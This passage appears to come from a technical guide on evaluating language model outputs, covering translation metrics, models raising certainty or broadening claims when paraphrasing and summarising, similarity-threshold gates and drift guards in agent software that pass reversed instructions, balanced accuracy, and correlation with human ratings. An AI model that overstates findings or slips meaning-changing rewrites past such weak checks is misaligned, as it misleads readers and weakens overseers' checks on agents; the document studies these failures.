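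Professional translators marked the errors, and doctoral students with translation experience marked the creative shifts, meaning places where a translator solved a difficult phrase by departing from the original. For example, an English story says that Sally "had emerged" from her book. The human Catalan version says that she had lifted her head, while the machine version says that she had come out. The researchers combined the two sets of marks into a creativity index:

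$$\text{index} = 100 \times \left(\frac{\text{creative shifts}}{\text{difficult phrases}} - \frac{\text{error points} - \text{praised solutions}}{\text{words in the original}}\right)$$

For English to Catalan, the corrected translations had an average index of 15.2 and the machine translations −31.6. But BERTScore was slightly higher for the machine translations (79.9 compared with 79.3), and COMET was also higher for them (68.8 compared with 67.6). For English to Dutch, both metrics gave the corrected versions higher scores, which matched the professionals' judgment.

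Across nine metrics, the highest correlation with the professionals' error marks was 0.39, for BLEURT. The highest with creative shifts was 0.2, and four metrics had negative correlations. These figures are very uncertain. The human translations served as references, so most of the metrics had only 18 translations to score, and a correlation of 0.39 from a sample that small is compatible with anything from about −0.1 to 0.7. The study gives good examples of metrics scoring the worse translation higher, but it is too small to show how often that happens.

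The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 to mark errors. It marked 15 of the 38 solutions that the professionals had singled out for praise.

### From "may" to "is"

Dropping a hedge changes few words but can matter a great deal. If the reference is "The new treatment may have lowered the rate of infection", the overconfident "The new treatment has lowered the rate of infection" gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.84. "Infections possibly became less common because of the new treatment" keeps the uncertainty but gets 0.40.

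In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change the certainty of a single sentence when they rewrite it. One radiology report listed lung disease among several possible explanations for a finding. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease.

The change in certainty is *c*(output) − *c*(source), where *c* is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1. The distortion rate is the share of outputs for which this change isn't zero. Instead of calculating *c*, the researchers showed both sentences to GPT-5.4-mini, without revealing which was the original, and asked which expressed more certainty. They asked twice, reversing the order the second time, and treated contradictory answers as a tie.

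| Task | Lowest distortion rate of five models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% | 64.0% |
| Rewrite a scientific finding as news | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Paraphrase a sentence from a radiology report | 24.3% | 38.3% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 12.5% | 26.8% |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise a sentence's certainty as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for the medical sentences. Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

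People often disagree about certainty, which makes the totals hard to interpret. When 129 people judged 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini's judgments correlated better with the average human judgment (0.47) than a typical individual's did (0.34), but it must still have misjudged many pairs. Random mistakes could inflate the distortion rate but wouldn't explain why increases outnumber decreases, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its frequency.

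Summaries of research can also overstate findings by leaving out the conditions that applied. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. One abstract reported that certain weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" without mentioning the dose, the placebo or the 26-week period.

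The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. On medical abstracts, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Summaries by Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals, so summarising doesn't inevitably lead to overgeneralising.

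The definition of a generalisation was broad enough to include any change from the past to the present tense, such as when "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats became "does not significantly increase" them in a summary of a finding about coffee. Many readers would consider that harmless, and it is a much smaller change than the one to the dulaglutide finding. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that such generalisations can be justified, but argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the scope of the original. The percentages therefore show how often models broadened a claim, whether or not the change misled anyone.

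The two studies found different effects of temperature and prompting. Peters and Chin-Yee found that generalisations were much rarer at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely next word, while Belem and colleagues found that choosing words this way increased distortion. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalisation in the first study, but prompts reduced distortion somewhat in the second. The tasks, models and prompts all differed, so an evaluator can't safely rely on a setting from either study instead of checking the outputs.

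Neither study calculated ROUGE, BERTScore or embedding similarity, so they show how often certainty and scope change but not how often a metric would still give the changed text a high score. The references may also contain fewer hedges than they used to. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while the frequency of assertive words such as "prove" stayed level. This is consistent with researchers using AI to edit their abstracts but doesn't prove that they did. If evaluators use such abstracts as references, an output that leaves out a hedge will match them more closely than one that keeps it.

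## What happens when a similarity threshold decides whether an output passes?

A *similarity gate* is a software check that turns a similarity score into a decision. The software embeds two texts, takes the cosine between the embeddings and compares it with a constant, the threshold τ. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) gives the rule as a formula, which amounts to

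$$\text{accept} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(\mathbf{e}_1, \mathbf{e}_2) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

According to the paper, many search systems only need the second text to be about the same thing as the first, while some applications must accept it only if it expresses the same proposition. Both use the same similarity formula.

### Default thresholds

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits gates in software for AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks. Two of the gates come from LlamaIndex and LangChain, popular libraries for building such software. In the table, "yes" means the cosine similarity is at or above the threshold.

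| Gate | Question it decides | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex's answer grader | Is this answer correct? | 0.80 |
| LangChain's redundancy filter | Is this document a duplicate? | 0.95 |
| Answer cache | Can an earlier answer be reused for this question? | 0.80 |
| Drift guard in a deployed system | Is this rewrite still the same instruction? | 0.60 |

Frias also searched public code for similar gates and opened 11 of the 36 candidates. Nine of those were real gates, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. The search was too small and informal to show how common these gates are.

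Developers can also build the same check with standard evaluation tools. OpenAI's text-similarity grader can use cosine, BLEU or several other metrics, and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders* require developers to set a pass threshold for it. The documentation for Arize's *Embedding distance*, another evaluation tool, gives 0.7 as an example of "close enough".

LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* page includes a false pass among its examples. The answer "The sky is yellow" scores 0.918 against the reference "The sky is blue". The example uses a threshold of 0.6, but the answer would also pass at the default of 0.8. According to the page, a high score doesn't always mean the answer is correct, because similarity mainly captures relevance.

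A default threshold is also risky because encoders use different parts of the cosine scale. An engineering team wrote on the software site InfoQ about a cache it had built for a bank's customer questions. The cache returned a stored answer whenever a new question had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with an earlier one. The team tested it with seven encoders on 1,000 versions of 100 common questions. Depending on the encoder, between 19.3% and 99% of all questions got a wrong answer.

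The 99% figure came from two encoders. With each of them, every question after the first cleared the threshold. The cache started empty and stored a new answer only when no earlier question was close enough, so it returned its single stored answer 999 times and was right nine times. Choosing a separate threshold for each encoder, from 0.7 to 0.93, reduced wrong answers to between 13.4% and 27.2% of questions. The test included typos and vague requests such as "I need to stop something I did", so ordinary traffic might be easier.

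### A guard that passed everything

The drift guard in Frias's audit compares a rewritten instruction with the original and is supposed to flag changes in meaning. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that preserved it.

| Rewrites | Lowest cosine | Highest cosine | Stopped by the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 with a changed meaning | 0.832 | 0.9997 | 0 |
| 15 faithful | 0.869 | 0.993 | 0 |

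One of the 56 had a cosine similarity of 0.9608, even though it changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into one to give it to them.

The guard passed every faithful rewrite, but it also passed every unfaithful one, so this result doesn't show that its scores separate the two. A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped, because the two groups' score ranges overlap almost completely. At 0.97, for example, the guard would have stopped the drug reversal, but it would also have stopped some faithful rewrites and still passed the worst of the other unfaithful ones.

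For each kind of change, Frias also calculated the AUROC, which here is the chance that a faithful rewrite scores higher than a changed one. The 56 rewrites came from two sets, one made within the project and one written separately.

| Change | Project's own set | Separate set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
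| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

An AUROC of 0.000 means that every instruction with a weakened obligation scored higher than every faithful rewrite. The two sets contained only five and ten faithful rewrites, so the figures are rough, but in both sets changed obligations and quantities were harder to detect than negations. This fits the earlier DEMETR results for numbers.

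The guard might have stopped rewrites that changed the topic, though the audit had none. Stopping those would be useful, but much more limited than checking whether an instruction still means the same thing.

### Why a useless gate can be 95% accurate

Suppose an agent rewrites 1,000 instructions and reverses the meaning of 50. A check that passes every rewrite is 95% accurate, because the other 950 should pass, but it catches none of the reversals.

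*Balanced accuracy* avoids this problem by giving equal weight to the two kinds of output, however rare one of them is:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{bad outputs rejected}}{\text{all bad outputs}} + \frac{\text{good outputs accepted}}{\text{all good outputs}}\right)$$

Compare the gate that passes everything with one that catches most of the reversals but also rejects a tenth of the good rewrites:

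| | Passes everything | Catches most reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals rejected | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Good rewrites accepted | 950 of 950 | 855 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 89.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Plain accuracy can favour a gate that misses more failures. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example in which two judges checked 1,000 responses for safety violations, and 8.3% of the responses contained one. The first judge found 76% of the violations and the second found 57%. The first had lower accuracy (0.85 compared with 0.90) but higher balanced accuracy (0.81 compared with 0.75).

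Frias measured balanced accuracy at five thresholds taken from real software and vendors' advice: 0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. Across nine encoder configurations and two tasks, the 90 results ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525. Accepting or rejecting every output would score 0.5.

In the earlier example of wrong numbers in summaries, the similarity threshold passed 90% of the wrong summaries and 95% of the correct ones, so it barely reduced the error rate. These rates give a balanced accuracy of 0.525.

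Such a gate is also nearly useless for comparing models. Collot and colleagues show that a check shrinks the true difference between two models' failure rates by a factor of

$$J = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1$$

At 0.525, *J* is 0.05, as it would be for a gate that passes 95% of good rewrites and 90% of reversals. If one model reverses 5% of instructions and another reverses 25%, this gate would reject about 5% of the first model's outputs and 6% of the second's. An evaluator would probably conclude that the models were equally reliable.

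Frias got these 90 results by applying each threshold to every encoder, including encoders for which nobody had chosen it, so they aren't a test of 90 products. The test of the two libraries at their default settings also used Frias's own texts. On those texts, LlamaIndex's grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. LangChain's filter treated the document that disagreed as a duplicate and discarded it in 20% to 90% of cases.

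### Separating the decision from the wording

People usually change only a word or two to reverse an instruction but most of the words to restate it. A test made of naturally written examples therefore can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of meaning, a flaw it shares with many of the negation tests described earlier.

Frias separated the two with a two-by-two design. Each original instruction gets four variants, which either keep or reverse the decision, in wording that is either close or distant. Here is an illustration for the instruction "Withhold the drug if the patient reports chest pain":

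| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Withhold the medicine if the patient reports chest pain | Anyone whose chest hurts must not receive this medicine |
| Opposite decision | Administer the drug if the patient reports chest pain | Anyone whose chest hurts must still receive this medicine |

Frias measured closeness with the Jaccard index, which is the number of different words two texts share divided by the number of different words across both. Each variant in the left column shares seven of nine words with the original, an index of 0.78. Each variant in the right column shares only "chest", one word of 16, an index of 0.06. In Frias's texts, natural reversals averaged about 0.72 and full restatements about 0.06.

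Comparing the rows within one column tests whether the score changes with the decision when the wording is equally close, and comparing the columns within one row tests whether it changes with the wording when the decision is the same. These comparisons test the score's *discriminant validity*, meaning that it doesn't merely track some other property.

The set had 80 pairs, built from ten original texts for each of two tasks. One task was to tell whether two hypotheses were the same, and the other was whether a constraint had survived a rewrite. Frias first tried writing the pairs by hand, but the overlap still differed between the pairs that agreed and those that didn't. A language model wrote the final pairs, and Frias matched the overlap across the two groups without using any of the encoders under test.

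| Comparison | AUROC across encoders and tasks |
|---|---|
| Close or distant wording, same decision | 0.975–1.000 |
| Same or opposite decision, equally close wording | 0.440–0.815 |
| Distant restatement or close reversal | 0.000–0.040 |

The last row reproduces a natural but unmatched test. The AUROC was 0.000 in 13 of the 18 combinations of encoder and task, so every reversal scored higher than every faithful restatement. An encoder that ignored meaning would score close to 0.5 on a fair test. An evaluator could get a perfect result in those 13 combinations by accepting only texts with low similarity, but that would be an absurd way to check whether an output followed an instruction.

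Some encoders did much better in the matched comparison. When a reversal and a paraphrase were both close to the original, the two best encoders distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 across the two tasks. The deployed guard's encoder configuration scored only 0.535 and 0.440 on the matched tests, averaged over close and distant wording. Switching encoders would therefore improve results on a matched test, but it wouldn't necessarily fix the guard.

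The common belief that embeddings can't represent negation comes partly from unmatched tests. Frias suggests that unmatched tests also explain a 2019 study by Blagec and colleagues, in which biomedical sentences paired with their negations scored higher than pairs that really were similar. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about medical images, found that paraphrases using negation were further from the original question in an encoder's embedding space than those that replaced individual words, even when the clinical meaning was the same. Contrary to the common belief, that encoder was evidently sensitive to negation, but it responded to the form of the sentence as well as its meaning.

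Frias withdrew an early claim that encoders neglect meaning because the test behind it hadn't controlled for wording. Reversals moved the embedding less than restatements did in all 180 comparisons, which looked like strong evidence, but the reversals were also much closer in wording to the original. When the wording was matched, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

The evidence for individual encoders is thin. Each cell of the design had only ten pairs, and the best AUROC, 0.90, has a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.00. One annotator labelled the pairs, and all the texts were short instructions or hypotheses in a similar style. AI agents, rather than independent researchers, reviewed the main claims, and nobody has yet repeated the study with human reviewers. The audit covered only one deployed guard. The finding that this guard stopped none of the 56 changed instructions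 is better supported than the ranking of encoders, because even the lowest cosine similarity was far above the guard's threshold.

### Why good encoders still make bad gates

An encoder can rank matched pairs well and still be of little use in a gate. Suppose it gives these cosines to the four variants of an instruction:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | 0.95 | 0.70 |
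| Opposite decision | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In both columns, the faithful version scores higher than the reversal, so the AUROC at matched wording is 1. But the same threshold applies to both columns. A threshold of 0.92 rejects both reversals but also the distantly worded faithful version. A threshold of 0.68 accepts both faithful versions but also the closely worded reversal. Balanced accuracy is 0.75 at either threshold.

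The natural inputs are worse still, because they mostly come from two of the four cells, the reversals that score 0.90 and the restatements that score 0.70. Any threshold low enough to accept the restatements also accepts the reversals. Unmatched tests are therefore misleading about what an encoder represents, but their inputs can resemble those a gate will receive.

In Frias's results, the best threshold for closely worded pairs differed from the best one for distantly worded pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. Frias tried to adjust for shared wording by training a simple model on both the cosine and the Jaccard index, and predicted in advance that it would work. The model scored 0.750 on the project's own set of rewritten instructions but 0.533 on the separately written set, where 0.5 is chance.

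The relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets. The faithful rewrites had Jaccard indices between 0.11 and 0.50 in the first set and between 0.06 and 0.79 in the second, separate set, so heavy overlap no longer meant that something was wrong. A team that tested this repair only on its own examples would have had good reason to release it. Replacing the encoder with one of the two best also failed on both sets (0.485 and 0.433). A model trained to judge entailment failed on the separate set too.

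### What a stricter threshold costs

Caches for AI answers provide evidence from far more texts. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, simulated a cache on 60,000 chatbot requests and 150,000 web searches. The cache reuses an old answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. It can return a wrong answer because questions such as "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription" are very similar but need different answers.

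| Threshold | Chatbot: reused | Chatbot: wrong | Search: reused | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

Raising the similarity threshold from 0.80 to 0.97 prevented most of the wrong answers to searches, but the cache also reused answers about two thirds less often. *TweakLLM* (2025) found a similar trade-off with questions from Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 90% of reused answers were right. At 0.97, with an extra model to rank the matches, 97% were right, but the cache found only about a fifth of the questions it could have answered.

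The error rates in the table are overestimates, however. The datasets count an answer as wrong if the two questions belong to different groups, but questions with the same meaning are sometimes put in different groups, such as "citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card". Based on a blind check by one annotator, Xin and Abouelseoud estimated that 82% of the supposed errors above a similarity of 0.97 in the chatbot data were acceptable answers, and 88% in the search data. The true error rate at that threshold would then be below 1% of requests in both datasets.

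Most of the errors at a threshold of 0.80 involve pairs scoring below 0.97, where the labels were more accurate. In that range, the annotator accepted only 23% of the answers labelled wrong and rejected 9% of those labelled right. A loose threshold therefore remains risky even after correcting for labelling errors.

A strict similarity threshold can work well when a high score nearly always means that someone has asked the same question again. It is a much poorer check on a rewritten instruction, because the rewrite starts from the original and will usually resemble it even if its meaning has changed.

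A strict threshold can also distort an evaluation by removing difficult examples. Researchers testing whether a model gives the same answer to a reworded question often use a cosine threshold to discard rewordings that may have changed the meaning. In *PSF-Med*, models changed their answers in 39.4% of cases when the paraphrase used negation, compared with 7.7% when it only replaced words. The negated paraphrases also had lower similarity to the original, so a stricter threshold would have removed more of the failures and made the models look more consistent than they were.

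A threshold chosen from labelled examples can still let bad outputs pass. *SPARTA* (2025) chose a threshold of 0.825 this way for a filter on reworded prompts. The filter also used a language model and text rules, but its precision was 0.671, so about a third of the rewordings it accepted weren't true paraphrases.

### Adding rules for known failures

Some developers keep the similarity threshold but add explicit checks for the changes it misses. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes an AI search agent that records facts as a subject, a relation and an object, and has to merge facts that mean the same thing. The researchers tested an encoder on generated pairs from 19 scenarios. Equivalent pairs consistently scored above 0.95, but so did some pairs that differed in a negation, a number or a relation, such as "investor in" and "CEO of".

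They kept a threshold of 0.95 and added three conditions for merging two facts:

- Either both relations are negated or neither is.
- If either fact contains a number, both contain exactly the same numbers.
- The relations themselves are similar enough, by their wording or their embeddings.

The software also tries swapping one fact's subject and object, so that "A founded B" can match "B was founded by A".

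It is sensible to use the encoder to find candidates and the rules to reject bad ones. But the paper doesn't report how many wrong merges remain, and requiring numbers to match exactly wrongly separates equal quantities written in different units or formats. For an agent collecting facts, this error only leaves a duplicate, but a hospital using the same rule to check rewritten instructions would reject some correct doses.

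The rules also cover only the failures that someone thought to test. Frias examined the test suites of four software components with similarity gates and found no pairs of texts that shared their wording but stated opposite decisions. Frias recommends adding such pairs, with changes to negation, scope, obligation and quantity, along with pairs that state the same decision but share no wording. A developer who had included the yellow sky as a test that must fail would have found the problem before releasing the gate.

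## How well do the scores agree with human judgement?

Much of the evidence so far comes from texts that researchers wrote to expose a weakness. To validate a metric, researchers usually collect ordinary model outputs, ask people to rate them, and calculate how strongly the scores correlate with the ratings. The metrics sometimes do well on this test, so we need to understand what a good result does and doesn't show.

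### What a correlation measures

Let *s*ᵢ be the metric's score for output *i* and *h*ᵢ the human rating, with a bar for the average. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. The Spearman correlation, the most common kind of rank correlation, applies the same formula to the outputs' ranks. Neither depends on the range of the scores, so a metric whose scores all fall between 0.85 and 0.93 could still correlate perfectly with human judgement.

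Disagreement between human raters limits how strongly a metric can correlate with their ratings. If two independent sets of ratings correlate with each other at *R*, even a perfect metric would correlate with either set at only about √*R*. For example, if *R* is 0.5, the maximum is about 0.71.

An *item-level* correlation compares the metric's score with the human rating for each output, which is relevant to deciding whether a particular output is acceptable. A *system-level* correlation averages the scores and ratings of each model's outputs before comparing them, which is relevant to deciding which model is better on average. A metric can correlate well with human ratings at one level and poorly at the other.

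### Two favourable results

*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to read vehicle warranty claims and recommend repairs. People used a six-step scale from 0 to 1 to rate how well the recommendations matched the repairs technicians had recorded.

| Metric | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Cosine between BERT sentence embeddings | 0.73 |
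| LLM judge | 0.72 |
| Cosine between weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.68 |
| BERTScore | 0.68 |
| BLEU | 0.58 |

These are good results, but the raters were judging how closely one text matched another, which is nearly what the metrics measure. If a technician recorded the wrong repair, a recommendation that repeated the mistake would get a high rating and a high score. Mo and colleagues mention that some records contain administrative notes instead of a repair.

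The researchers used the LLM judge to look for errors in 1,500 test cases and inspected the 81 that scored below 0.8. Many were acceptable answers that used different words or gave a different level of detail. Inspecting only the low scores can reveal good outputs that were scored too low, but not the failed outputs among the other 1,419.

Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated 20 passages by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. Half came from *On Mixtures*, a work of medical theory with two published English translations, and half from a collection of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English.

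At least two experts compared each of the 60 translations with the Greek, without knowing which model had produced it, and agreed on a list of errors. The translation's grade was

$$100 - 100 \times \frac{\text{minor errors} + 5 \times \text{major errors} + 25 \times \text{critical errors}}{\text{number of words}}$$

BERTScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with these grades (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.85), compared with 0.60 for COMET, 0.34 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BLEURT. BERTScore's result is impressive because the metric compares only the English texts, while the experts were judging accuracy against the Greek.

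### Feedback on student essays

Instructors can word the same point about an essay in many ways. In *SEFORA*, Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure whether a model's comments made the same points as an instructor's. Two annotators independently rated 120 pairs of comments from 0 (unrelated or contradictory) to 4 (nearly equivalent).

| Metric | Pearson correlation with the average rating |
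|---|---|
| BLEU and chrF (overlapping text) | Below 0.1 |
| BERTScore and two small sentence encoders | Below 0.3 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, best version | 0.67 |

Examples in the annotators' guidelines show how word overlap fails. "Too many repeated words" and "Try to broaden the vocabulary used" get a 4, although their ROUGE-1 is 0 because they share no words. "This paragraph is great!" and "This paragraph is a little choppy" have a ROUGE-1 of 0.6 but get a 0.

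The researchers tuned the input to reach 0.67. They put "Semantic content of instructor feedback on a student-written paragraph:" before every comment, and they report that the result depended heavily on such context. If they chose this wording using the same 120 pairs, 0.67 is probably a little too high.

Disagreement between the annotators doesn't explain the low correlations. The two annotators' ratings correlated at 0.76, which implies that their average has a reliability of about 0.86 and that a perfect metric would correlate with it at about 0.93. Even the best embedding fell well short of that.

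Vocabulary probably explains much of the contrast with the warranty claims. A repair usually has a standard name, so a correct recommendation tends to use some of the same words as the record. An instructor's comment has no standard wording, and praise and criticism of the same paragraph can look very similar.

### German law, where word overlap beat embeddings

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on German law exams in *BenGER* and found that embeddings were poorly suited to evaluating long, complex legal arguments. An LLM judge graded each solution out of 100 using a detailed marking scheme, and the researchers compared its grades with metrics that measured similarity to an expert's solution.

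| Metric | Item-level correlation with the judge's grades, 15 new exam cases |
|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.69 |
| METEOR | 0.61 |
| BLEU | 0.58 |
| BERTScore | 0.48 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.28 |

These correlations are with a judge's grades rather than people's, and the judge might have favoured solutions that resembled the expert's. Nagl and colleagues checked this with 45 solutions that three people had each graded without knowing who or what had written them. METEOR's correlation with the average human grade was about 0.72. The judge also tended to grade solutions with high overlap more harshly than the people did, which is the opposite of the suspected bias. With only 45 solutions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.84.

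The researchers attribute the result to the format of German exam answers. Students must state the legal rule, define its elements, apply them to the facts and draw a conclusion. Good answers therefore share set phrases and cite the same statutory sections. Exact matching is useful here because a different section number refers to a different law.

The length of the solutions may also have put the embeddings at a disadvantage. Average solution length on the new cases ranged from 691 to 2,355 words across the models, so an encoder with BERTScore's usual 510-token limit would cut off the later part of most solutions.

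BERTScore's correlation with human judgement ranged from below 0.3 to 0.75 across the warranty, essay and law studies, and the metrics' ranking changed too. This makes it hard to defend any general statement that a metric "correlates well with human judgement". An evaluator can't safely assume that a correlation measured on one task will hold for a new one.

### How six translations produced a good correlation

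Even on the same task, a good correlation can coexist with serious missed errors. Here is an invented example with six translations:

| Translation | Metric's score | Expert's grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 99 |
| B | 90 | 98 |
| C, which reverses a dosage instruction | 91 | 78 |
| D | 90 | 97 |
| E | 86 | 20 |
| F | 85 | 10 |

The Pearson correlation between the scores and human judgement is 0.95, but it falls to −0.52 without E and F, the two disastrous outputs. The high overall correlation comes almost entirely from the gap between those two and the rest. A threshold of 88 rejects E and F but passes C, which has the joint highest score.

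The Galen results follow this pattern closely. All three models did badly on two passages full of rare names for minerals and plants. The experts' grades for these six translations ranged from 0 to 65.8. BERTScore's correlation with the experts' grades is 0.75 across all 60 translations, but it falls to 0.26 if we recalculate it from the published scores without these six.

The six disasters all had BERTScores of 0.887 or lower and every other translation scored at least 0.890, so a threshold between those values would have rejected only those six. But an evaluator could have found such a narrow gap only after the experts had graded the translations. Of the 54 translations that would have passed, 15 contained at least one critical error. Two translations of one passage from *On Mixtures* both had a BERTScore of 0.910, although the experts gave one 99.7 and the other, which had two critical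 errors, 77.8.

COMET scored even some of the worst translations as high as good ones. It gave 0.733 to a translation graded 0, which had 13 critical errors, and 0.729 to a translation of another passage, graded 88.3.

Zainaldin and colleagues also calculated the correlations separately for the two works. BERTScore's was 0.85 for the drug recipes, where the quality varied widely, and −0.10 for *On Mixtures*, where nearly all the translations were good. A simple model shows how much of this difference to expect. Suppose the score is a constant plus *b* times the quality plus random error, where σ is the standard deviation of quality and σₑ that of the error. Then

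$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

The grades had a standard deviation of 26.2 for the recipes and 4.8 for *On Mixtures*. If *b* and σₑ stayed the same, this narrower spread alone would lower the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.28, which is most of the fall to the observed −0.10. Chance could account for much of the rest, because with 30 translations the observed value is compatible with true correlations from about −0.44 to 0.27.

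A metric validated on a mixture of good and terrible outputs may correlate with human judgement because it gives the terrible ones low scores. As models improve and rarely produce such outputs, the metric needs to detect a single serious error in an otherwise good text, and the earlier correlation is little evidence that it can.

The researchers found a warning sign that needed no reference translation: the share of a passage's words that were rare or absent in a large collection of Greek texts. This share was above 40% in the two disastrous passages and below 25% in every other passage. Its correlation with the average grade also depended partly on those two passages. The correlation was −0.97 across the ten drug passages and −0.71 without those two.

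Failed translations can also get high grades from humans. In a translation of 270 words, one critical error lowers the grade by about nine points, so a translation that misleads the reader about a drug can still score 90. The experts considered 87 good enough to convey the gist, but nine translations that scored above 87 had a critical error. The researchers therefore added a stricter rule that failed any translation with such an error, and the pass rate for the drug recipes dropped from 63% to 43%. With the cutoff at 87 alone, a metric that reproduced the experts' grades exactly would still have passed those nine.

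### What else could the score be tracking?

A correlation also doesn't show why the score and the ratings rise together. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. A score can have low construct validity and still correlate well with human ratings if some third property affects both.

Length is an obvious candidate. Suppose a score and a set of ratings correlate at 0.60, and that length correlates with the score at 0.80 and with the ratings at 0.75. The partial correlation, which removes the part of each that length predicts, is

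$$\frac{0.60 - 0.80 \times 0.75}{\sqrt{(1-0.80^2)(1-0.75^2)}} = 0$$

In this example, the score contains no information about the ratings beyond what we could learn by counting words.

The German law results seem to contain a real case of this. On the 15 new exam cases, METEOR's ranking of the twelve models had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the judge's ranking. Ranking the models by the average length of their solutions also gives 0.63. METEOR ranked the nine models with the longest solutions exactly in order of length.

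This doesn't make METEOR's ranking worthless, because longer solutions may be better if they cover more of the legal issues. It also doesn't show that length explains METEOR's agreement with human graders on individual solutions. But length is a poor guide to quality when a model pads its answers. Nagl and colleagues found that some solutions of more than 2,000 words got at most half marks for applying the law to the facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest solutions and ranked first on METEOR but fifth with the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked fourth on METEOR and ninth with the judge.

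Trying to increase a score can also make it a worse measure of the property it is supposed to track. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied long conversations between AI models that had no set topic. They used the cosine distance between embeddings to measure whether separate conversations explored different ideas. Of 13 kinds of intervention, only training the models to produce more diverse text significantly increased this distance.

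Kong and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the conversations had degenerated into repetitive and often nonsensical text. Each conversation repeated something different, which moved the embeddings apart. The researchers didn't count the increase as an improvement because, although the texts did differ, this wasn't the kind of diversity they wanted.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares seven automatic measures with human ratings of 200 stories, 100 written by people and 100 by AI models. The stories were rated on 11 qualities, such as originality and surprise. Most of the correlations between the measures and the ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, one of the seven measures, had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity.

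None of the seven measures compares a story with a reference, so these results aren't evidence against ROUGE or BERTScore. One measure uses sentence embeddings to calculate how much the sentences within a story differ from each other, and its correlations with the ratings were generally negative. Tutone and colleagues suggest that readers may dislike stories that introduce many different ideas without connecting them. If so, the measure may have captured variety accurately, but it would be a mistake to treat that variety as creativity.

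### Testing what a score measures

Li and colleagues propose the Construct Validity Protocol, a procedure for catching such mistakes. They designed it for social science, but most of it applies equally well to grading model outputs.

In the first phase, before anyone builds a metric, researchers define the property they want to measure and list the things a score might confuse with it, such as topic, style and length. They also collect example texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline. They then run the planned method on these examples and ask independent experts whether the ranking is plausible and which features of the texts seem to drive it.

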